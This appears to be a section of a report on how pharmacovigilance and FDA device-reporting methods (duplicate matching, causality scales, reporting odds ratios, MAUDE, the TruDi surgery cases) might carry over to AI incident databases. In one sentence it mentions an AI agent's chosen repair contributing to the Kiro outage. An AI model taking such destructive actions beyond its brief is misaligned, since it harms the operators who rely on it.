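About 70,000 New Zealanders were taking Eltroxin, a brand of the hormone thyroxine, when its manufacturer moved production from Canada to Germany in 2007. The tablets' inert ingredients, size, colour and markings changed, but the active ingredient stayed the same. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of suspected reactions to thyroxine in the previous three decades, and it received more than 1,400 in the next 18 months.

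bpac, a New Zealand organisation that advises on prescribing, counted 462 reports by 4 August 2008, of which 419 had arrived since news coverage took off in mid-June. Independent tests found that the new tablets contained the listed ingredients and delivered the same amount of hormone to the blood. Reports peaked at 492 in September and fell to 21 in November, after the government announced that it was approving another brand. Yet in mid-2009 about four-fifths of thyroxine patients were still taking the new Eltroxin. The reports had nearly stopped while most patients continued to swallow the supposed cause.

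Regional differences also suggest that media coverage increased reporting. Auckland, where the media paid little attention, had 31 per cent of the population and 16 per cent of the reports. Three regions with heavy local coverage had 22 per cent of the population and 41 per cent of the reports, or about 3.6 times as many per person as Auckland. Some of that coverage may have followed complaints from local patients, so the comparison does not show which came first.

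Faasse, Gamble and colleagues got closer to an answer in *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported* by comparing symptom reports from the month before each of three television stories with those from the month after.

| Television story | Median daily reports before | Median daily reports after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.5 |
| Second | 6 | 18.5 |
| Third | 12 | 15.5 (not a significant change) |

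Reports of the symptoms mentioned on television rose most, and after the second story they were the only ones to rise significantly. A change in the tablets would not explain why reports increased for the particular symptoms a presenter had just listed.

In *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) argue that the same episode was a success, because patients normally report very few reactions and the publicity brought reporting closer to where it should have been. They could be right. Tests of equivalence compare averages, so perhaps as many as 5 per cent of patients could have felt a difference between the old and new tablets. That would be 3,500 people, more than twice the number of reports. But many patients reported eye pain, itching and other symptoms that an incorrect thyroxine dose would not usually produce. The most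 likely explanation is a mixture. Some patients had a real problem that they would not otherwise have reported, some blamed the tablets for unrelated symptoms, and some fell ill because they expected to (a nocebo effect). We can't tell from the number of reports how many patients were in each group.

Something similar happened when New Zealand switched patients to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. According to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, the monitoring centre received an average of 6 reports a month before any news coverage, 25.5 after print stories and 79 in the months when television covered the switch.

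*Reverse translation of adverse event reports* (Maciejewski et al.) found that people reported side effects more often when a drug was in the news, and that reports also increased for other drugs that act in the same way. Specialists call this second increase a ripple effect. A lawsuit over one company's chatbot could plausibly increase the number of incident records about its competitors.

### How vigiMatch finds duplicates

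Duplicate reports can make a few cases look like a safety signal. OpenVigil's *Cave-at document* describes a strong statistical link in the FDA's 2008 data between abnormal dreams and the combination of a stop-smoking drug and a painkiller. The link was based on 13 reports, which came from three patients.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre has used a program called vigiMatch for over a decade to find such duplicates in VigiBase. The program has to do more than look for identical reports, because a follow-up may add a new symptom or correct a date, much as a later lawsuit gives AIM a second, different record of one event. Identical reports can also describe different patients, since a vaccination campaign can give the same vaccine to hundreds of children of the same age on the same day, and several may run a fever.

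VigiMatch instead asks how much more likely a match would be if two reports described the same case than if they described unrelated ones. Suppose a drug appears in a fraction f of all reports. Two unrelated reports both mention it with probability f × f, while two reports of a single case both mention it with probability close to f. The ratio is therefore about 1/f:

**score for a matching drug ≈ log₂(1/f)**

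A match on a drug that appears in one report in 10,000 adds about 13.3 points, while a match on a common painkiller that appears in one in 20 adds about 4.3. Mismatches subtract points, but fewer for symptoms than for drugs, because two people may code the same symptom differently. Missing information does not change the score.

The 2025 version of the program combines such scores for age, sex, drugs, reactions and dates, including dates it extracts from the written account. It multiplies each score by a weight learned from known duplicates and flags a pair if the total passes a threshold. It compares only reports that share a drug and a broad class of reaction, and it rejects pairs whose age, sex and dates, taken together, count against a match.

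Barrett and colleagues let each version run through billions of random pairs until it had flagged 100, which a doctor then checked.

| Version | True duplicates among 100 flagged pairs | Share of known duplicates found |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, drugs | 41 | 24–53% |
| 2025, drugs | 54 | 40–86% |
| 2025, vaccines | 92 | 80–85% |

Even the better version is wrong about nearly half the drug pairs it flags. The checking was also somewhat subjective. A second person labelled the same pairs, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.67, so they disagreed a fair amount about what counts as a duplicate.

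The older version's worst mistakes concerned Africa. It measured how rare a drug was across the whole world, so it treated a shared medicine as strong evidence of a duplicate even when that medicine was routine in the country concerned and uncommon only elsewhere. For one country with 19,042 reports, it would have removed 5,679 as suspected duplicates, almost 30 per cent. The doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no duplicates. The new version measures rarity within each country and would remove 286. Fifteen pairs is a small sample, but it shows that automatic cleaning can delete reports of real harm from the places that report least. An AI incident database that tuned its matching on American news could likewise delete reports of separate Indian or Albanian scams that share a script.

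Preventing duplicates is easier than finding them. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* recommends giving each case a worldwide identifier that every sender leaves unchanged when passing the case on, but senders do not do this consistently. Barrett and colleagues could link only about 65,000 pairs through such identifiers, and estimated in an early check that about a quarter of such links were wrong.

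### Grading the evidence in a single case

A drug-safety report records a suspicion that a drug caused an adverse event, and causality assessment estimates how likely that suspicion is to be correct. The WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC) devised a widely used set of six categories for this.

| Category | What the assessor needs to find |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing, no other explanation, recovery after stopping the drug, and a distinctive reaction, confirmed by a second exposure if necessary |
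| Probable | Reasonable timing, recovery after stopping the drug, and no likely alternative |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Timing that makes a link improbable, and another plausible explanation |
| Conditional | More information is needed before anyone can judge |
| Unassessable | The information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it |

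The last two categories would be the most useful to AI databases. "Conditional" would have suited the 2021 Tesla crash in Spring, Texas, until investigators read the car's data.

The WHO-UMC method leaves the assessor to weigh the evidence. The Naranjo questionnaire, which Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981 in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*, replaces some of that judgement with a score. Its ten questions give a total between −4 and 13. A reaction that scores 9 or more is rated definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful.

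For the woman with the rash, the answers to five of the questions are unknown: those about a second exposure, a placebo, the level of drug in her blood, the effect of changing the dose, and past reactions to similar drugs. Each unknown answer scores zero. The other five questions give the following totals.

| Question | No other cause | She also had a virus | Nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do earlier reports establish this reaction? | +1 | +1 | +1 |
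| Did the rash begin after she took the drug? | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it fade when she stopped? | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Is there objective evidence of the rash? | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | **7, probable** | **4, possible** | **5, probable** |

The third column shows a weakness in the scale. A case rates as probable if nobody looks for a virus, but only as possible if a more diligent doctor finds one. Any scale for AI incidents that gave no points for missing information would have the same flaw, and news reports leave out a lot of information.

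The questionnaire made assessors more consistent. In Naranjo and colleagues' own test, two physicians and four pharmacists judged 63 suspected reactions. Using only the usual definitions of definite, probable, possible and doubtful, pairs of assessors agreed on 38 to 63 per cent of cases (kappa 0.21 to 0.40). When they scored the same cases with the questionnaire weeks later, pairs agreed on 83 to 92 per cent (kappa 0.69 to 0.86).

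### A shared vocabulary for reactions

Patients describe the same symptom in many ways, so counting reports of it requires a dictionary of standard terms. The Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which the FDA and VigiBase both use, has five levels. A coder who reads "felt sick to my stomach" picks a matching phrase at the lowest level, and that phrase belongs to the preferred term *nausea*. The next two levels group related symptoms, and the top level is gastrointestinal disorders. Researchers can count at whichever level suits their question. Panajotovikj and Mestres found 24,537 preferred terms in use across four national and international databases, and 39 per cent of them appeared in all four.

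Because the vocabulary is so detailed, one coder may choose *nightmare* where another chooses *abnormal dreams*, which splits a cluster of cases in two. Coding habits also change. The share of FAERS reports from the Americas coded as medication errors or other mistakes in using a product rose from 1.4 per cent before 2015 to 5.1 per cent afterwards. Panajotovikj and Mestres think that greater awareness of the category and changes in coding may explain this better than an increase in mistakes.

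MedDRA mostly describes what happened to the patient and leaves the cause to a separate judgement. Someone who disputes that an antibiotic caused a patient's rash can still agree that the patient had a rash. Many AI incident categories, such as "overreliance and unsafe use", include a presumed cause.

### The reporting odds ratio

Report counts alone can't show how often a drug causes a reaction, so pharmacovigilance specialists instead check whether the reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. For example, a reaction might appear in 40 of the 1,000 reports about one drug (4%) and in 1,000 of the 99,000 reports about all other drugs (about 1%).

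| | Reports with the reaction | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|
| This drug | A = 40 | B = 960 |
| All other drugs | C = 1,000 | D = 98,000 |

The odds that a report about this drug mentions the reaction are 40 to 960, or about 0.042. For the other drugs, they are 1,000 to 98,000, or about 0.010. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) divides one by the other:

**ROR = (A / B) ÷ (C / D) = (40 / 960) ÷ (1,000 / 98,000) ≈ 4.1**

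A ratio of 1 would mean that the reaction is no more prominent for this drug than for others. The ratio here is 4.1, which is high enough to justify a closer look.

If a television programme then links the drug to the reaction, and the number of such reports doubles from 40 to 80 while the other three cells stay the same, the ratio becomes (80 / 960) ÷ (1,000 / 98,000), or about 8.2, although nothing about the drug has changed. A confidence interval does not correct for this, because it allows only for chance, and the programme prompted the extra 40 reports. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is the square root of 1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 3.0 to 5.6 before the programme and 6.4 to 10.3 after it, so the two intervals do not overlap.

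If the programme had instead doubled every kind of report about the drug, to 80 and 1,920, the ratio would have stayed at 4.1. Publicity distorts the ratio only when it increases reports of some reactions more than others, as happened with Eltroxin. It can also lower the ratio. If a scare about different drugs doubled C to 2,000, the ratio for this drug would fall to about 2.0, an effect specialists call masking.

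The reason the ratio cannot measure risk shows up when the terms of a count replace the letters. Leaving aside duplicates and false attributions, A is the drug's exposure E times the rate of the reaction and the chance that someone reports it. B is the same exposure times the rate of all other reactions and the chance that someone reports those. In A / B, the exposure cancels:

**A / B = (rate of this reaction × its chance of being reported) ÷ (rate of all others × their chance of being reported)**

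Researchers can therefore calculate the ratio without knowing how many people take the drug, but for the same reason it doesn't measure what share of them the drug harms. Forty reactions among 10,000 users and 40 among 10 million produce the same ratio of 4.1. A drug that causes every reaction twice as often as its competitors would have a ratio of 1 for every reaction, and a very safe drug with a single mild side effect would have a high ratio for that side effect.

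Patients' illnesses can also produce a high ratio. Maciejewski et al. mention that diabetes appeared in the data as a side effect of diabetes drugs. *Comparative real-world safety profiles of selective β1-adrenergic receptor blockers* warns that reports of suicidal behaviour may reflect the psychiatric illness rather than the drug, and that a few reports can produce an extreme ratio.

The method generates many suspicions. Panajotovikj and Mestres used the proportional reporting ratio, a similar measure that compares shares instead of odds, and flagged any drug and reaction with at least five reports and a lower confidence limit above 1. In FAERS alone, 1.6 million combinations met these criteria, 21 per cent of all those reported there. A flagged combination is not necessarily a danger of the drug. *Disproportionality Analysis of Hematologic Adverse Event Signals Associated with Venetoclax*,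 which calculates such ratios for a leukaemia drug, states that they should be treated as signals and not as estimates of incidence or causal risk. A signal is a reason to read the case reports, or to compare patients who did and did not take the drug.

### What carries over to AI

The AI databases could adopt several of these practices with little change. Editors could grade the evidence for each causal claim, use the same identifier for an event in every database that records it, and publish how often their software merges or splits events wrongly. Researchers could copy the Swiss study by searching the files of a few hospitals, courts or call centres for AI-related harm and checking how much of it had reached a database. This would let them estimate p for at least some harms.

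The causality scales need more adaptation. They treat another plausible cause as evidence against the drug, which makes sense when a rash came from either an antibiotic or a virus but not both. Broad permissions and the agent's choice of repair probably combined to cause the Kiro outage, so a scale that subtracted points for the permissions would understate the agent's part.

Doctors rarely give a patient a suspect drug again on purpose, because doing so can be dangerous. An AI investigator, by contrast, can give a dosing tool the same inputs a hundred times in a test environment and count how often it suggests the fatal dose, without risk to anyone. This requires the original inputs and the exact version of the system, and its owner may not have kept them.

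An analyst could in principle calculate reporting odds ratios for AI incidents, for example to check whether sudden braking makes up a larger share of the records for one company's cars than for everyone else's. But most combinations of an AI system and a type of harm would have well under five records, because AIID is much smaller than FAERS. With duplicates removed, FAERS holds about 20 million reports, some 11,000 times AIID's highest incident number.

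Pooling years of records would provide more data, but records under the same product name may describe different systems. The thyroxine in a tablet is the same molecule it was 30 years ago, and when Eltroxin's inert ingredients changed, the regulator could find out what had changed and test the new tablets. A chatbot can keep its name while its developer replaces the model, rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to new tools. Grouping records by product name therefore combines different systems, but separating them by version may leave only one record for each.

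Dose is also hard to define for AI use. A doctor can record a drug dose as 100 micrograms a day, which makes it possible to answer the Naranjo questionnaire's question about whether a larger dose made the reaction worse. Nobody has an equivalent unit that covers both a teenager who talks to a chatbot for six hours a night and an engineer who lets an agent delete files once.

Finally, drug researchers can estimate exposure from sources outside the reports. FAERS has no reliable figures for use either, but the 2017 study of statins divided its report counts by estimates of use from national surveys of visits to doctors and hospital clinics. AI companies rarely publish how much people use a given version of a system, for what purpose or in which country, and no public survey yet provides those figures.

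## What medical-device reporting shows, including for devices with AI

Compulsory reporting is an obvious remedy for gaps in voluntary reporting, and American law already requires it for medical devices such as pacemakers, insulin pumps and surgical navigation systems. Some of these devices now contain machine learning. Manufacturers submit more than 95 per cent of the reports, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation.

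The search page of the FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* sets out who has to report to whom.

| Who reports | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | FDA | FDA | FDA |
| Importers | FDA and manufacturer | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| Hospitals, nursing homes and similar facilities | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty |

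A company or hospital must report a death or serious injury once it has information that "reasonably suggests" a device may have caused or contributed to it. Manufacturers and importers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. Doctors, patients and others can report voluntarily.

Most reports therefore describe something closer to a near miss than to a harm. HealthDay (2025) lists 13,587 deaths, about 1.55 million injuries and about 2.87 million malfunctions among manufacturers' initial reports between September 2019 and December 2022. Treating the total of 4.4 million as a count of injured patients would overstate injuries almost threefold, even if the devices had caused every reported injury.

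The FDA plans to replace MAUDE with AEMS, a merged reporting system it launched in March 2026. At launch, it said the replacement would happen in May. The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published in mid-July, still relied on MAUDE, so the change evidently took longer or left both systems running. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, notes that the launch of AEMS does not change what they must submit. The faults that researchers have found in MAUDE's reports are therefore likely to continue in AEMS.

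In *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA warns against using the reports to calculate how often harm occurs, track changes in that rate, or compare devices. It gives much the same reasons as for drugs, including underreporting, unverified causes and a lack of data on device use. A company can file a report while denying that its device contributed to the event.

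Mandatory reporting creates some duplicates. If a patient dies in hospital and a device may have contributed, the hospital has to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer, which then has to tell the FDA too. A report that involves two devices also appears twice in search results. But MAUDE handles later findings better than AIM does, because a follow-up report keeps the original number however late it arrives and so doesn't become a new event.

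### Misfiled, late and hidden reports

In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death* (2021), Lalani, Kunwar and colleagues used software to search the written accounts in MAUDE reports from the end of 1991 to April 2020 for phrases that suggest a death, such as "patient expired". They estimated that 23 per cent of the reports in which a patient died, or about 31,500, were filed under another category, such as injury or malfunction.

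Some of these reports were probably in the right category, which would put the share of deaths that companies misfiled below 23 per cent. The FDA says that a report that mentions a death belongs in the death category only if the reporter believes the device was, or may have been, a factor. If a woman with a faulty insulin pump dies as a passenger in a car crash, for example, "malfunction" is the correct category.

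Manufacturers file nearly all the reports, so the company that made a pump usually decides whether the pump may have killed someone. Researchers who count only the reports in the death category accept the company's judgement, but if they count every report that mentions a death, they will include some deaths from car crashes.

Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report an event after learning of it, and five working days for certain high-risk events. In a study published in the BMJ in March 2025, Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues checked the 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022 against the 30-day limit. According to MedTech Dive, 71 per cent arrived on time, 4.5 per cent between 31 and 180 days after the company learned of the event, and 9.1 per cent later still. The remaining 15.5 per cent had missing or invalid dates.

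The BMJ Group press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* states that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. That figure appears to include reports with unusable dates. About 600,000 reports are known to be late, and two-thirds of those were filed more than six months after the company learned of the event.

MedTech Dive attributes over half of the delays to three manufacturers and 13 devices. If one of these companies cleared its backlog in a single month, a chart based on the date of receipt would show a sudden wave of failures. MAUDE also records the date of each event. Using that date avoids the problem when it is right, but recent months will still look safer than they were until the late reports arrive.

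For decades, the FDA also let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports, under a programme called alternative summary reporting. According to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*, companies reported more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions this way in 2017. Over a million reports, spanning about 15 years, were in a database that only the FDA could open. The public could request details under freedom of information law, but an answer could take up to two years. An FDA spokeswoman said the programme let the agency review events more efficiently without losing quality.

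Someone had noticed these harms, connected them to a device, recorded them and told the regulator, but a surgeon searching the public database would not have found them. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and has since published the old reports as downloadable files, although MAUDE's ordinary search may not find them. A manufacturer that had to switch from spreadsheets to individual reports would suddenly have seemed much more dangerous.

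*Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) describes a BMJ study which found that the FDA still allowed summary reporting after 2019, under exemptions that it never made public. In 57 per cent of these summary reports, the company described an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. In 38 per cent, it gave "insufficient information" as the device problem. In 11 per cent, it wrongly stated that the report covered only one event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

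MAUDE has fields that show whether an entry is a summary and how many events it covers, so researchers can adjust for merged events. The adjustment fails when the company enters the wrong number.

### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. A Reuters investigation, published in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), compared the FDA reports from before and after the change.

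| | Before machine learning (about three years) | After (about four years) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 8 | At least 100 |
| Reports per year | About 2.7 | At least 25 |
| Injuries | 1 | At least 10 people |

The later reports include a leak of the fluid that surrounds the brain, a puncture at the base of a patient's skull, and two strokes after damage to a major artery. Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved errors about where the surgeon's instruments were.

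Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had an operation in Fort Worth in June 2022 in which the surgeon inflated a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon and that he injured a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he did not know he was near the artery. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her swelling brain room, and more than a year afterwards she still had difficulty walking.

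In May 2023, Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation with the same surgeon and suffered a stroke that day. Her lawsuit alleges that Acclarent wanted AI in the device as a marketing tool, that the surgeon had warned of unresolved problems, and that the company set "as a goal only 80% accuracy for some of this new technology". Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting documents secret. One of the two lawsuits says the device was arguably safer before the company added AI.

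Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it only distributed TruDi and did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use". The company also said that no credible evidence connects the system or its AI to any of the alleged injuries.

Integra is right that the reports show only that TruDi was implicated. Integra's second statement is harder to defend, because Acclarent had already warned customers about a dangerous fault in TruDi.

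The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) describes the fault, in which one version of the TruDi software displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. Possible consequences included a fluid leak and damage to the base of the skull, both among the injuries in the reports. The FDA gives the cause as a "software design change" and does not mention machine learning.

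The recall therefore shows that TruDi's software could mislead a surgeon, but it weakens the case against the AI by offering another explanation for some of the reports. It probably has little bearing on the strokes, since both lawsuits describe balloon operations. According to Acclarent, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and finds a short, safe path between two points that the surgeon chooses, so an error in locating an instrument could come from another part of the system. But if the software mislabelled the anatomy, a surgeon could still misjudge what the instrument was about to touch.

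### How eight reports could become a hundred

The reports could have increased this much even if TruDi was no more dangerous than before. The second period was about a third longer than the first. Suppose surgeons also performed two and a half times as many TruDi operations a year, hospitals and the company reported two and a half times as large a share of the problems, and each reported problem produced one and a half times as many reports. Then the number of reports would rise by a factor of

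**4/3 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 12.5**

which is exactly the increase from 8 to 100. These multipliers are invented, but none is far-fetched for a product in its first seven years on the market.

Injuries are a better basis for comparison than malfunctions because people are less likely to overlook them, but there were only 11. If surgeons had used TruDi equally often in every year and the true injury rate had never changed, the chance of finding at most one of those injuries in the first three of the seven years would be about 2 per cent, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But if surgeons performed twice as many operations a year in the last four years, that chance rises to about 15 per cent, and a modest improvement in reporting would raise it further. The increase in injuries could therefore reflect a more dangerous device, greater use or better reporting.

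Separating the explanations would require information that the FDA reports don't contain.

| Possible reason for the increase | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Machine learning made TruDi worse | Whether the AI feature was on in each operation, and logs of what it displayed |
| Another software change made TruDi worse | Problems per operation for each software version, with the recalled curettes counted separately |
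| Surgeons operated more often | The number of TruDi operations each year |
| Surgeons took on harder cases | The type of operation, and how many patients had unusual anatomy or earlier surgery |
| People became more alert to problems | Monthly reports before and after the AI announcement, the recall and the lawsuits, compared with reports about a rival system |
| The company changed its reporting practice | Its complaint files, and its rules for deciding which complaints to pass on |

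The recall probably prompted some reports. Acclarent's letter asked hospitals to pass the warning to staff, post a copy where people would see it, and phone the company about any harm or quality problem. This is good safety practice and also an example of stimulated reporting. The change of owner in 2024 could have altered how staff handled complaints. Reuters published its findings after the period it counted, so its story can't explain the increase but could affect later totals.

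The most informative comparison would be between operations with the AI feature on and operations with it off, in the same hospitals and years. Staff alertness and the company's reporting practice would then be roughly the same for both groups. Hospitals would still have to check whether surgeons turned the feature on mainly for difficult cases.

Both stroke patients had the same surgeon, which also complicates the lawsuits. He had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. If he used the system far more often than most surgeons, he would be more likely to have two such cases even if neither he nor the device was at fault. His number of operations and his results without TruDi would help settle this, but neither is public. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the continuing lawsuits.

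### The same operations in the AI Incident Database

Ralph's operation is the 2022 case mentioned earlier that took about four years to reach AIID. Its entry, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026), dates from late March 2026, about seven weeks after the Reuters story. Fernihough's operation got a separate entry in June, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026). Separate incident numbers are correct because the two patients had strokes in different operations.

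Both records rely on the same Reuters article. It was the only report in Ralph's record at first, and Fernihough's record contains it and a Futurism article based on it. Without the Reuters article, AIID might have neither record, although the FDA already held reports of the injuries. The records cover only two of the ten or more people the reports describe as injured. The others had no named plaintiff's story for an editor to summarize.

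The AIID records help a reader learn what happened because they identify the lawsuits, give the dates of the operations, and include the companies' denials. MAUDE has many more events but often much less information about each. To avoid counting a stroke twice, a researcher combining the two databases would have to match an FDA report that may omit personal details with an AIID record that names the patient.

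### Studies of AI devices in MAUDE

Several groups have looked beyond TruDi and searched the whole database for AI. The first difficulty is finding the right reports. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* searched for products whose codes identify them as software that is a medical device in its own right. It found 215 reports among the 5.1 million from 2015 to 2019, or about one in 24,000. Such a search misses software built into a larger machine and includes software that uses no AI.

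In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) started with devices known to use machine learning and read 266 reports of safety events involving them, filed between 2015 and October 2021. About 16 per cent described actual harm. In 82 per cent, the main contributor was the data that went into the device, such as a poor image, rather than the algorithm's handling of it. Only 7 per cent of the events arose from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm as those that arose from the device itself.

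Those findings matter for deciding what to fix. If a scanner produces a blurred image and the software misreads it, better image checks might prevent more errors than a better algorithm. Counting every such report as an "AI failure" would obscure the problem with the image.

In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley, Krevat and colleagues examined whether AI had contributed to the problems described in 429 reports about devices that use AI. The problem was potentially related to AI in 108 reports (25 per cent), and another 148 (34 per cent) did not contain enough information to tell. AI's share would be at most 25 per cent if it contributed to none of the unclear cases, and could be as high as 60 per cent if it contributed to all of them. Reading more reports of the same quality would not narrow that range.

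*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. A few products accounted for nearly all the reports, so a claim about how "AI devices" fail that relies on this total is mostly about those products. The many devices with no reports may include safe ones, rarely used ones, and ones whose errors nobody noticed.

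In the newest count, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of 1,357 products that use AI, which the agency says is incomplete. At least 115 of these reports, about 8 per cent, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. That share doesn't measure how often AI caused the problem, because ordinary software can fail in an AI device, and a nurse who reports that a monitor missed an irregular heartbeat may have no reason to mention an algorithm.

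The FDA's standard problem codes do little to help identify reports involving AI. For device reports received from late April to late August 2026, openFDA, the agency's public data service, lists 11,850 under "Computer Software Problem" and 156,996 under a code for incorrect, inadequate or imprecise results. A wrong prediction by a machine-learning model could reasonably go under either code, and none of the 40 most common codes mentions AI.

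Even a report that names AI can leave its role unclear. In June 2025, someone told the FDA that the algorithm in Sonio Detect, which helps analyse fetal ultrasound scans, was mislabelling body parts. The report mentioned no harm to a patient, and the manufacturer's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

Medtronic faced at least 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company reviewed all 16 and concluded that only one was a real miss by the device. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or data display problems. If Medtronic is right, counting the reports overstates the device's misses sixteenfold. But the company would not fully explain each case, so outsiders have no verified count.

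Recalls offer somewhat better evidence, because someone has investigated the product and the FDA assigns a cause. According to Reuters, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that AI devices may reach the market with more undiscovered faults, although, as the TruDi recall shows, those faults may not be in the AI itself.

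### How a duty to report changes the biases

Compulsory reporting removes some of the preference for vivid cases. In openFDA's figures for the same four months of 2026, the most common problem code was "Failure to Osseointegrate", with 172,790 reports, mostly about dental implants that failed to fuse with the bone. Such failures are very unlikely to interest journalists, so a news-based database would probably contain none of them.

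But the reporting duty gives the manufacturer great influence over what reaches the database. The manufacturer decides whether its product may have contributed to an event, chooses the category and often writes the account. It can report only events it learns about, and that often depends on doctors and nurses who have no personal duty to report. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals. About 45 per cent had encountered harm involving a medical device, and about 17 per cent had ever reported any. The surveys varied widely, but they suggest that many problems never reach the manufacturer.

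Under a similar duty, AI developers would probably report many dull failures that newspapers ignore, but they would also decide which outputs count as failures. The table compares the three kinds of reporting.

| | News-based AI databases | Drug reports | Device reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Journalists write the stories, and volunteers, editors or software select them | Patients and health professionals by choice; manufacturers must forward reports | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals by law; doctors and patients by choice |
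| Proof of cause | Usually an allegation is enough | A suspicion is enough, though specialists may grade the evidence later | It is enough that the device may have contributed |
| Duplicates | Later stories can become new records, and databases overlap | Several people may report one case; matching software finds some duplicates | Hospitals and manufacturers may both report; follow-ups keep their number, but summaries merge events |
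| Selection | Favours sudden, novel and newsworthy harms | Misses most reactions and responds to publicity | Favours events that manufacturers hear about and judge reportable |
| Exposure data | None in the records, and seldom available elsewhere | None reliable in the reports, but surveys can provide estimates | None in the reports; hospital and sales records could provide estimates |

Mandatory reporting has done least to provide exposure data, meaning how often a device is used. The law can require Acclarent to report a stroke during sinus surgery with its TruDi device, but nobody has to report the TruDi operations that went well.

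## Whether coders agree, and what their agreement proves

Handley, Krevat and colleagues found that AI may have contributed to 25 per cent of 429 device problems, but that figure depends on how they read the reports. If another team had read the same reports and found 40 per cent, nobody would know which figure to use. Researchers therefore ask two or more coders to label the same records separately, and measure how far they agree. The coders may be people or language models.

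### Kappa, alpha and rare labels

The plain percentage of records on which coders agree is misleading, because even coders who label at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two coders, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

**κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)**

Po is the share of records on which the coders agree. Pe is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

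Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 records describes a malfunction.

| | Coder B: malfunction | Coder B: not a malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| **Coder A: malfunction** | 2 | 3 |
| **Coder A: not a malfunction** | 3 | 92 |

They agree on 94 records, so Po is 0.94. Each coder uses the label "malfunction" for 5 per cent of the records. If they picked at random, both would say yes to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of records and no to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 per cent. Pe is therefore 0.905, and

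**κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37**

Kappa is low because malfunctions are rare. Coders who rarely apply a label will agree on most records regardless of what they read, and 92 of these 94 agreements are on records that neither coder called a malfunction. The coders agreed on two of the eight records that at least one of them called a malfunction. If each coder had applied the label to half the records and they had still disagreed on six, kappa would have been 0.88.

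Each coder would report five malfunctions, but they mostly chose different records, so matching totals are not evidence of agreement. Kappa is also unstable when a label is this rare. If coder B changed one no to a yes to match coder A, kappa would rise from 0.37 to 0.52.

A low chance-corrected score for a rare label is a warning to anyone who wants to count that label, even when the label's rarity explains the score. *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful AI-generated images, reports that two annotators agreed on 96 per cent of images but had a chance-corrected score of only 0.56, and correctly attributes the gap to the uneven split between labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records describe real malfunctions, and two coders each label 95 per cent of records correctly, making their mistakes independently. Each would find all but two or three of the malfunctions but would also mislabel 47 or 48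 other records as malfunctions. Their kappa would be about 0.45, and each would count about 95 malfunctions, almost twice the true number.

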